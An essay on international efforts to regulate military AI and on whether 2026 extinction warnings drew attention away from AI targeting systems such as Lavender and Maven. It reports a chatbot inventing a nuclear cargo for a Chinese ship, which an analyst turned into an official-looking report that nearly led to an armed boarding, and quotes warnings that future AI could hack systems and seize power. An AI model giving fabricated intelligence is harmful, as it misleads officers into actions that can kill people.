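A series of summits on responsible military AI has a broader scope than the Geneva talks but even less authority. The Dutch government held the first in The Hague in February 2023, before the extinction statement. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that also covers decision-support systems. China declined to endorse it. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the commitments, and the US and China were among those that did not.

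### What states agreed in 2026

The experts met in March, days after the US had begun bombing Iran. Varella (2026), a campaigner who follows the talks, writes in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that just over 40 states were ready to negotiate from the draft at the start of the week and more than 70 by the end, after a group of African states and some others joined. The American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Human control concerns whether a person can direct or stop the weapon, while good faith concerns the person's state of mind. An officer could sincerely believe that a building was a naval base with no way to check.

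By summer the draft had lost some of its strongest parts. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called it a sufficient basis for negotiations but objected to two omissions. The draft had no ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and delegates had removed a rule limiting such weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. The ICRC explained the rule with the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to carrying civilians. A weapon that still treats the bus as a military vehicle will kill the passengers. The school at Minab was a similar case, because its record had not been updated after the building changed.

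The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. A week later, states described the result differently, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Dutch chair called it monumental. Austria's delegate said it was quite below expectations, because a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had been removed. Britain and China welcomed the report without asking for a treaty. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, wanted each state to decide for itself how people should control these weapons, and claimed they could reduce harm. Turkey had said on the day of adoption, according to another United Nations transcript, that the text should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument.

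Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the review conference in November to start formal treaty negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names the US, Russia and Israel as opponents. Delegates argued over a few words until after 4 a.m. on 21 November. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

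States settled on two more years of work. The experts may now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, which goes beyond their earlier mandate. A News reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement that kept a treaty possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Nakamitsu was also disappointed that the procedural dispute had stopped the conference from reviewing how well states were following the existing convention, at a time when civilian casualties were rising.

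### Why the same states kept refusing

Russia and the US each took nearly the same position in 2026 as in 2021, and the extinction statement published between those years made no visible difference to either. The critics' claim is weaker for rules than for the other three kinds of attention, because the record shows who objected and what they said, and none of them argued that superintelligence deserved the time instead.

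Military rivalry is a better explanation. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* attributes the lack of agreements to governments' worry that limits would help their opponents. China's diplomats have at times supported some kind of ban, but CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* calls this position strategically ambiguous and reports that the Chinese army is racing to automate nearly every part of warfare.

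Compliance is also hard to check. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors enforced the 1987 treaty on medium-range nuclear missiles. Two types of Soviet missile looked identical from outside, but only one was illegal, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable instrument exists for AI. An inspector can't tell from the outside of a drone whether its software waits for permission to fire, and the owner could change the software after the inspector left. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for binding limits, and suggest starting with measures that build trust, such as being open about military research.

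Extinction warnings could still have worsened rivalry, a concern raised in *Nature*'s 2023 editorial, but Russia's refusal in 2021 shows that governments didn't need such warnings to behave this way.

### Do the talks cover software that proposes targets?

The UN talks on autonomous weapons don't cover targeting systems such as Lavender and Maven. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) quotes the expert group's mandate, which is limited to "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems". The group's December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), described such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". Lavender and Maven are not weapons, and an officer approves their recommendations.

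The definition the group adopted in September depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its makers designed it to do. According to the chair, a weapon counts as autonomous if people give it only a category of target, such as tanks, and it works out which objects to attack. The chair distinguished this from a particular formation that staff have identified themselves, which implies that a weapon that attacks only that formation falls outside the definition. At Minab, staff had approved a fixed building as the target before anyone launched the missile. A treaty based on this definition would have covered neither the missile nor the software that helped to rank the target.

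This gap matters more than it did when the talks began, because the best-documented harm from military AI since then has involved human approval. Blanchard and Bruun found in June 2025 that no international forum was dedicated to decision-support systems. They also point out a gap in existing law. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether any new weapon would be lawful to use, but lawyers disagree about whether software that recommends targets needs this check. The Red Cross thinks it does if the software is part of a weapon or influences how people use one.

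They set out three options for governments:

- **Add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons.** Diplomats could use what they have learned in a decade of arguing about people and machines. But those talks deliberately avoid singling out any technology, and so might miss problems specific to AI, such as those caused by the data it learns from. The extra subject could also dilute a debate that already struggles to reach agreement.
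- **Start a new process.** It could deal with over-reliance on software from the beginning, but would need states willing to set it up.
- **Do nothing specific.** States would then rely on existing law and on general discussions of military AI.

Blanchard and Bruun think there is a case for each option and that the choice will depend on political will, but they recommend that states consider a dedicated process.

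The experts at the UN talks had 30 days in three years and spent them on autonomous weapons, as their mandate required. Autonomous weapons would have crowded out targeting software if a delegation had tried to add decision support to the talks and others had refused for lack of time. But the debate about autonomous weapons also produced concepts that people now apply to targeting software, including meaningful human control. Blanchard and Bruun add that the interest in decision support is part of a wider debate about the safe use of AI in society. They warn that moving the subject into the weapons talks would cut it off from the concerns that had put it on the agenda. On their account, general worry about AI has helped to bring attention to targeting.

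### The Future of Life Institute's two causes

The Future of Life Institute, one of the best-known organisations concerned about AI extinction risk, has also campaigned against autonomous weapons, which is evidence against the idea that concern about extinction draws attention away from weapons. In July 2015, eight years before its letter calling for a pause in AI training, the institute published an open letter asking for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed it. In 2017 the institute worked with Russell on *Slaughterbots*, a short film about tiny drones that hunt people down, and campaigners showed it to diplomats in Geneva. The next year it organised a pledge not to help build lethal autonomous weapons. In Vienna in April 2024, its co-founder Jaan Tallinn was still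 calling for a ban.

This is good evidence that a person can campaign on both subjects, and that the institute's interest in one did not end its work on the other. It doesn't show how the institute divided its money and staff after 2023, when extinction risk became front-page news. If its spending on the weapons campaign fell while its total budget grew, that would be some evidence that work on extinction risk crowded out work on weapons within the institute.

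The 2015 letter described armed quadcopters that search for people who fit certain criteria, but it expressly excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones "for which humans make all targeting decisions". Project Maven didn't exist at the time, and it was reasonable to treat a human decision as the safe case. But the strikes that critics now complain about fall largely within that exclusion. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who signed the extinction statement, co-sponsored a similarly narrow bill in April 2023 to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control. Neither the letter nor the bill would have affected how an analyst confirms a target.

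Signing a letter did not bind Hassabis or Musk for long. Hassabis later defended Google's decision to drop its promise about weapons, and Musk's company xAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon in 2025.

The groups that campaign against autonomous weapons for humanitarian reasons have moved further towards addressing AI used in targeting. Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of Stop Killer Robots, now wants a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. Article 36, a British co-founder of the campaign, has proposed separate rules for software. These organisations' concern has evidently spread from one kind of military AI to another, which largely fits the complements reply. But they started from the law of war rather than fear of extinction.

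### Proposals aimed at targeting itself

More than 200 civil-society groups, led by Amnesty International and the digital-rights organisation Access Now, made the broadest demand of 2026. They called for an immediate halt to the use of AI in military targeting, including to generate and rank targets. They also want states to disclose the AI they use in current wars, and technology companies to have a binding duty not to contribute to violations of the law of war (Landes, *200 Groups Demand Ban on AI in Military Kill Chains*).

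The halt would directly address how software lengthens target lists, which better accuracy can't do. Its drawbacks depend on what counts as targeting. A ban on generating and ranking targets could still allow software that warns of nearby civilians, but a ban on all AI in the kill chain would not. A halt is also unlikely to happen for now, since states that won't restrict weapons with no human operator are unlikely to give up software that people operate. Disclosure is a more modest request and might achieve more, because hardly anyone outside the military can tell which strikes used AI.

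Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* proposes that AI should never be the primary basis for a decision about life and death. States would have to make these decisions traceable and disclose any harm, and people would have a right to keep their personal data out of military systems. In Airwars' fictional case, the limit on AI would rule out treating a score of seven out of ten as proof that Christo was a fighter. A military could evade this limit by having an analyst add a sentence of agreement and calling that the basis, so the rule would need a test of what the analyst had checked. The right over personal data would be difficult to use in a war, since someone like Christo would be unlikely to get the army across the border to delete his phone records.

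The US House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would require the Pentagon to extend its AI policy to software that supports or materially influences operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to attack. Maven does most of these things. The provision would therefore cover much of what the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons leaves out, though the Pentagon would still write the policy.

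An essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), argues that the bill doesn't go far enough. It proposes a rule based on a software engineering practice, in which a team that has used up its allowance of failures stops releasing new features until it has fixed the cause. If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military would have to suspend the system in comparable missions, submit to an independent review and publicly explain the system's role. After Minab, this could have meant suspending Maven on the first day of a war in which it went on to support almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

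A commander would resist a suspension, and could dispute whether the evidence was credible or the next mission was comparable. The rule would also need someone outside the chain of command to decide when it applied, because otherwise the officers with most to lose from a suspension would make that decision. It would work only if the military recorded its use of AI, which it apparently had not done for the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

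Two agreements from September 2026 have "super intelligence" in their names, and according to press accounts neither regulates targeting. On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed one of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. These terms concern how companies govern themselves. An auditor could in principle ask about military customers, but Judge Lin found that Anthropic itself couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

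Four days earlier the US had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The reported terms don't mention targeting or specify whether an accident with a military system would count as an incident. The two countries had already made one specific commitment on military AI in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

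## The extinction warnings of September 2026

Both agreements came at the end of a month in which extinction warnings reached a mass audience. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post drew more than 100 million views, according to EURweb's *AI Researcher Quits Anthropic with Chilling Warning*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, which was his own estimate and not the company's.

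Cook writes in *Super-intelligent AI won’t kill us* that such warnings were old but had previously made little impression on the media. This time broadcasters covered them immediately. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied only "Wow", according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreement between companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Sam Altman and Elon Musk also called for a slowdown.

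The main findings on the Minab school came out in the middle of this alarm:

| Date | Extinction risk | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Coxon resigns and Hubinger gives his estimate | |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay | |
| 17 September | | The UN mission reports on Minab |
| 18 September | | CNN reports a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship |
| 19 September | | Bloomberg reports over-reliance on Maven before the Minab strike |
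| 29 September | Donald Trump and six technology companies sign the White House accord | |

### Whether the warnings mentioned war

Neither Coxon nor Hubinger mentions armed forces in his widely quoted lines. Coxon predicted systems that could "hack anything" and acquire power and resources of their own. Both men said current models are not an extinction threat. Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper that the worst these models can do is perhaps hack into something and damage infrastructure, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

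That answer is good evidence for the critics. Six months earlier, the US military had used Claude, the model made by the company Coxon had just left, for "target identification" before the attack on Iran, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI Industry’s Moment of Gloom, Doom, and Profit* (2026). Coxon had national attention when he described the worst that today's AI could do, and he left this out. But he was explaining why current models couldn't outwit humanity, so he was probably thinking of what a model might do by itself rather than how an officer might use it. He may also have raised military use elsewhere, since he wrote a long thread and gave several interviews.

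Other people connected the two subjects. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* quotes Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long warned that superintelligence could end humanity, as saying that a single false output in a military operation could lead to friendly fire or even nuclear war. The Mother Jones article from March covered both the fears of people leaving AI companies and Claude's part in the Iran strikes, so a journalist can address the two subjects together, at least when a war has just begun.

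Coxon anticipated one charge, writing that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives soften their language in public and express more fear in private. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* still treated the warning with suspicion, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a projected valuation of $2 trillion. A sales pitch would be meant to raise share prices, but AI shares fell during the alarm, as Lennard (2026) acknowledges in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*.

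At the end of the month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that a leaked copy of Anthropic's prospectus warned of "existential risks to humanity". The warning is weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders worry about such risks, because a company about to sell shares has a legal reason to list anything that could go badly wrong.

Coxon's sincerity does not affect the complaint about distraction, because a warning takes up the same amount of time on a news programme whether or not it is sincere.

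### The charge that obedient AI is the danger

Critics restated the distraction argument within days. On 10 September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that constant attention to end-of-the-world fantasies had made matters worse when AI was already causing harm. He also defended Coxon against personal attacks and thought him well placed to testify to what people at the two companies believe. Four days later Lennard called talk of existential risk "highly convenient" for anyone who wanted to avoid AI's known harms. According to the article's subtitle, people in this debate are being asked to ignore data centres and "AI war machines".

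The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* argues that speculation about out-of-control AI helps people avoid thinking about AI that is "fully obedient to its human masters". Its main example is Lavender. On 22 September the commentator Caitlin Johnstone (2026) similarly wrote that the obvious threat was AI under the full control of people who are "stupid and evil", rather than AI escaping control.

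This objection is stronger than the one critics made in 2023. They contrasted speculative harms with real ones, and people worried about extinction could reply that more reliable AI would help with both. That reply fails if researchers learn to make AI do exactly what its owners want, because a system like Lavender would then follow a rule allowing 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior fighter more closely than before.

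Two proposed laws might not restrain a military that wants to use AI for targeting. A House bill unveiled in July, weeks before Coxon's post, would require a "kill switch" for AI systems, but the Israeli military could already have stopped using Lavender on any day of the war, and a switch doesn't help when the operator wants to keep the system running. According to Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a hostile account, Anthropic was promoting a draft bill that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. Even if that threshold applied to military use, an army could bomb ten houses and kill ten people in each without reaching it in any one strike.

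But obedience describes Gaza much better than the other cases critics now cite, including Johnstone's examples of Minab and the Chinese ship. In those two cases, people acted on false information they had failed to check. Nobody at CENTCOM wanted a school on the target list, and the analyst in the ship case didn't ask a chatbot to invent a nuclear cargo. According to Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026), Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender described this problem more accurately in a Guardian essay, arguing that policymakers concentrate on hypothetical superintelligence and overlook the danger of using unreliable AI where mistakes can do serious harm.

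The two complaints call for different remedies. Better engineering might have helped with the ship, and some of the people who fear extinction work on that kind of engineering, but it would not stop an officer who has run out of targets from lowering Lavender's threshold. The Nation proposes punishing people who commit war crimes with AI, which would address the officer's conduct. It also calls for governments to nationalise AI companies. That seems poorly suited to the problem of too much obedience, because it would put Claude under the direct control of the government whose missile hit the school.

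The Guardian essay also suggests that talk of superintelligence might do harm in another way. A Slovenian news report, 24ur's *CNN: Umetna inteligenca skoraj povzročila tretjo svetovno vojno*, relays the essay as saying that the government had come to depend on error-prone systems that their makers sell as almost superintelligent. Officers who believe that claim may check the systems' output less. This would be a problem of misplaced trust rather than lost attention, so even daily news coverage of targeting might not fix it. Nobody has shown that the analyst in the ship case trusted the chatbot for this reason.

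Critics of the extinction warnings give war more attention than they did in 2023, when Gebru and Bender's reply to the pause letter mentioned no armed force, but some still put other harms first. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), a column of 30 September, says that the warnings distract from environmental damage and job losses, and mentions Minab only at the end. David Marcus (2026) wrote *Big Tech invented AI doomsday to duck real life problems* for Fox News, and the problems he named were social media addiction, biased algorithms and the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. In November Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said that doom was "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats, which can include much besides air strikes, as Mills (2026) reported in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing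 all the attention" from immediate threats*.

Some people who wanted the extinction talk to stop didn't want to discuss targeting either. Shyam Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which makes Maven. In an interview that Fox News posted on 16 September, three days before Bloomberg's article on Maven, he called the belief that AI will end humanity a "doomsday cult". He wanted Americans to think about jobs and prosperity, according to Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026). If extinction warnings drew attention away from targeting software, Sankar had a reason not to criticize them. He evidently thought they were bad for business, perhaps because frightened politicians might regulate AI, including Palantir's products.

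More attention doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The Los Angeles Times column says that the military relied on AI to identify the school as a target, but cites no source, and the school was in the target database before Maven received it. Johnstone writes that a Pentagon report "officially concluded" that over-reliance on Maven contributed, but the Pentagon had published nothing, and the claim came from Bloomberg's anonymous sources.

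### A false report about a Chinese ship

In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, published by The Intercept on 28 September, Biddle (2026) accuses the technology industry, politicians and the media of being transfixed by whether rogue AI will end humanity, while few ask the same question about the Department of Defense. His example is an incident, reported by CNN ten days earlier, that could have led to fighting between two nuclear powers.

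In the spring, during the war with Iran, an analyst in US special operations asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and answered that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the answer as a standard intelligence report, the kind officers trust, and sent it out. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* gives this account of CNN's findings.

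Four sources told CNN that the military made plans to intercept the ship, and two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and another source said that military aircraft were already in the air, according to Report.az's *AI-generated report nearly triggered US operation on Chinese ship* (2026). Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

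CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the difference is small, because the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick". The Hindustan Times reported that neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command had made an official statement. The Western Journal attributes the story to the Department of War, but its only origin seems to be CNN's anonymous sources. The number of sources makes it likely that an operation was under way, but how close it came to a war is one person's judgement.

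Other writers made the incident sound more dramatic. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* refers to a planned attack, while CNN's sources described an interception and a boarding. Biddle writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required the crew or the Chinese navy to resist, the fighting to spread, one side to use nuclear weapons, and the resulting war to kill everyone. Nobody can sensibly estimate the probability of that sequence, though the same is true of many routes to extinction that begin with a superintelligence.

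American intelligence has been wrong about a Chinese ship before, without AI. In 1993 the United States accused the *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. That offers limited comfort, because an agreed inspection is much safer than an armed boarding during a war. The new part of the 2026 error was how easily one analyst could turn a wrong answer into an official-looking report, and that colleagues who read it couldn't see how the analyst had reached the conclusion.

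Justin Lynch, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group on technology and national security, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the system was a chatbot, not an autonomous weapon or a tool built for targeting, and that the analyst probably shouldn't have used it that way. He is right, but that makes rules harder to write. A law that covered Maven might not cover an analyst using a general-purpose assistant. About three million people have access to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil, for which OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT in February.

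The human check worked this time. The officials who stopped the operation questioned where the report had come from, while the people reviewing the school at Minab apparently did not question where its label had come from. The officials may have looked harder because the ship was Chinese. A commander has less reason to worry about the consequences of a mistake when the target is a suspected fighter's house in Gaza or a truck in Somalia.

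That difference also limits how far the incident supports the critics' case. Someone who cares only about catastrophe has an obvious reason to study the ship, because the incident might have led to a great-power war. If the people who warned of extinction in September ignored it, a fixation on AI that acts by itself is a more likely explanation than their concern about extinction, which should have led them to study it.

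The claim in Biddle's headline that "No One Seems to Care" is too strong. The shipping news site gCaptain carried the story on the day CNN published it, in Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026), and so did Engadget. The next day, Report.az in Azerbaijan covered it, as did Geo News in Pakistan, in *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). Gebru and Bender based an essay on it two weeks later. The news outlets mostly repeated CNN, though, and a story can be covered that widely without leading to a hearing, an inquiry or a change in what analysts may do with a chatbot.

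### Counting the stories

The Nation cites one poll figure, from the data scientist David Shor, showing that 64% of American voters think it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. In 2024, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI among the most likely causes of extinction. The difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much concern grew, because the British respondents had to think of AI themselves, while Shor's voters were agreeing or disagreeing with a statement about it. Shor's figure also doesn't show whether worried voters cared less about air strikes. To find that out, a pollster would need to ask the same people about both subjects before and after the warnings.

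The critics' claim about news coverage also rests on impressions. Johnstone describes the media as "flooded" with speculation about extinction, and the Los Angeles Times column says that hardly a news website or cable show had resisted it, but neither gives a count. They are probably right that extinction coverage jumped, but to show that it displaced other stories, they would need to count those stories too.

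September 2026 is an unusually good month for such a count, because Coxon's resignation had nothing to do with any war. A researcher could count the stories on AI in military targeting that a fixed set of newspapers and broadcasters ran each week from early July until mid-November. For comparison, the researcher could count the same outlets' stories on a war in which AI targeting is not an issue and no major battle or ceasefire falls within the period.

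Suppose, with invented numbers, that the outlets ran 20 targeting stories a week before 8 September and 12 a week afterwards, while stories on the comparison war fell from 50 to 40 a week, perhaps because the 25th anniversary of the 11 September attacks took up space. If targeting coverage had also fallen by a fifth, there would have been 16 stories a week. The further drop of four would suggest that extinction stories displaced targeting stories, but it wouldn't prove it, since a defence ministry might have stopped answering questions that month. Four would be an underestimate if extinction stories also displaced some coverage of the comparison war, because the one-fifth fall would then include part of their effect.

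A rise in targeting stories would not refute the critics. If the number went from 20 a week to 45, they could say it would have reached 60 without Coxon. The comparison war couldn't show whether they were right, because nothing had happened in it to make editors want more such stories.

The Minab findings make it difficult to isolate the warnings' effect on coverage of military AI. The UN mission, CNN and Bloomberg published on three successive days, beginning nine days after Coxon's post, and each report would have increased that coverage even without the warnings. Only the period from 8 to 16 September had the warnings but not the new findings. It begins the day after Labor Day, when American newsrooms return from the summer, and is too short to show any but a very large effect.

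The researcher would also have to decide what counts as a targeting story. The articles in The Nation and the Los Angeles Times begin with Coxon and go on to discuss Lavender or Minab. Common Dreams' *Apologies to Caligula* similarly connects the fear of killer robots to the deaths at the school. Without the alarm, their writers might have chosen other subjects that week, in which case the extinction warnings added to the coverage of targeting. The researcher would need to count such articles separately, because they are commentary and depend on facts that others reported. Keyword searches would cause further problems. On 13 November the Pentagon gave the name "Super Intelligence Office" to the office whose portfolio includes Maven, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), so a search for "super intelligence" now returns stories about targeting software.

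Comparing outlets would avoid some of this problem. Every newsroom could read the Minab findings on the same days, but some had given Coxon far more space than others. If the outlets that ran the most extinction stories followed up on the Minab findings less than they had on the March and June reports on the strike, while the others kept up their interest, the timing of the findings could not explain the difference. Bylines would be more direct evidence. If a defence reporter wrote about Maven in August and then spent the second half of September on Coxon and Amodei, that would be a case of crowding out, which an editor could confirm.
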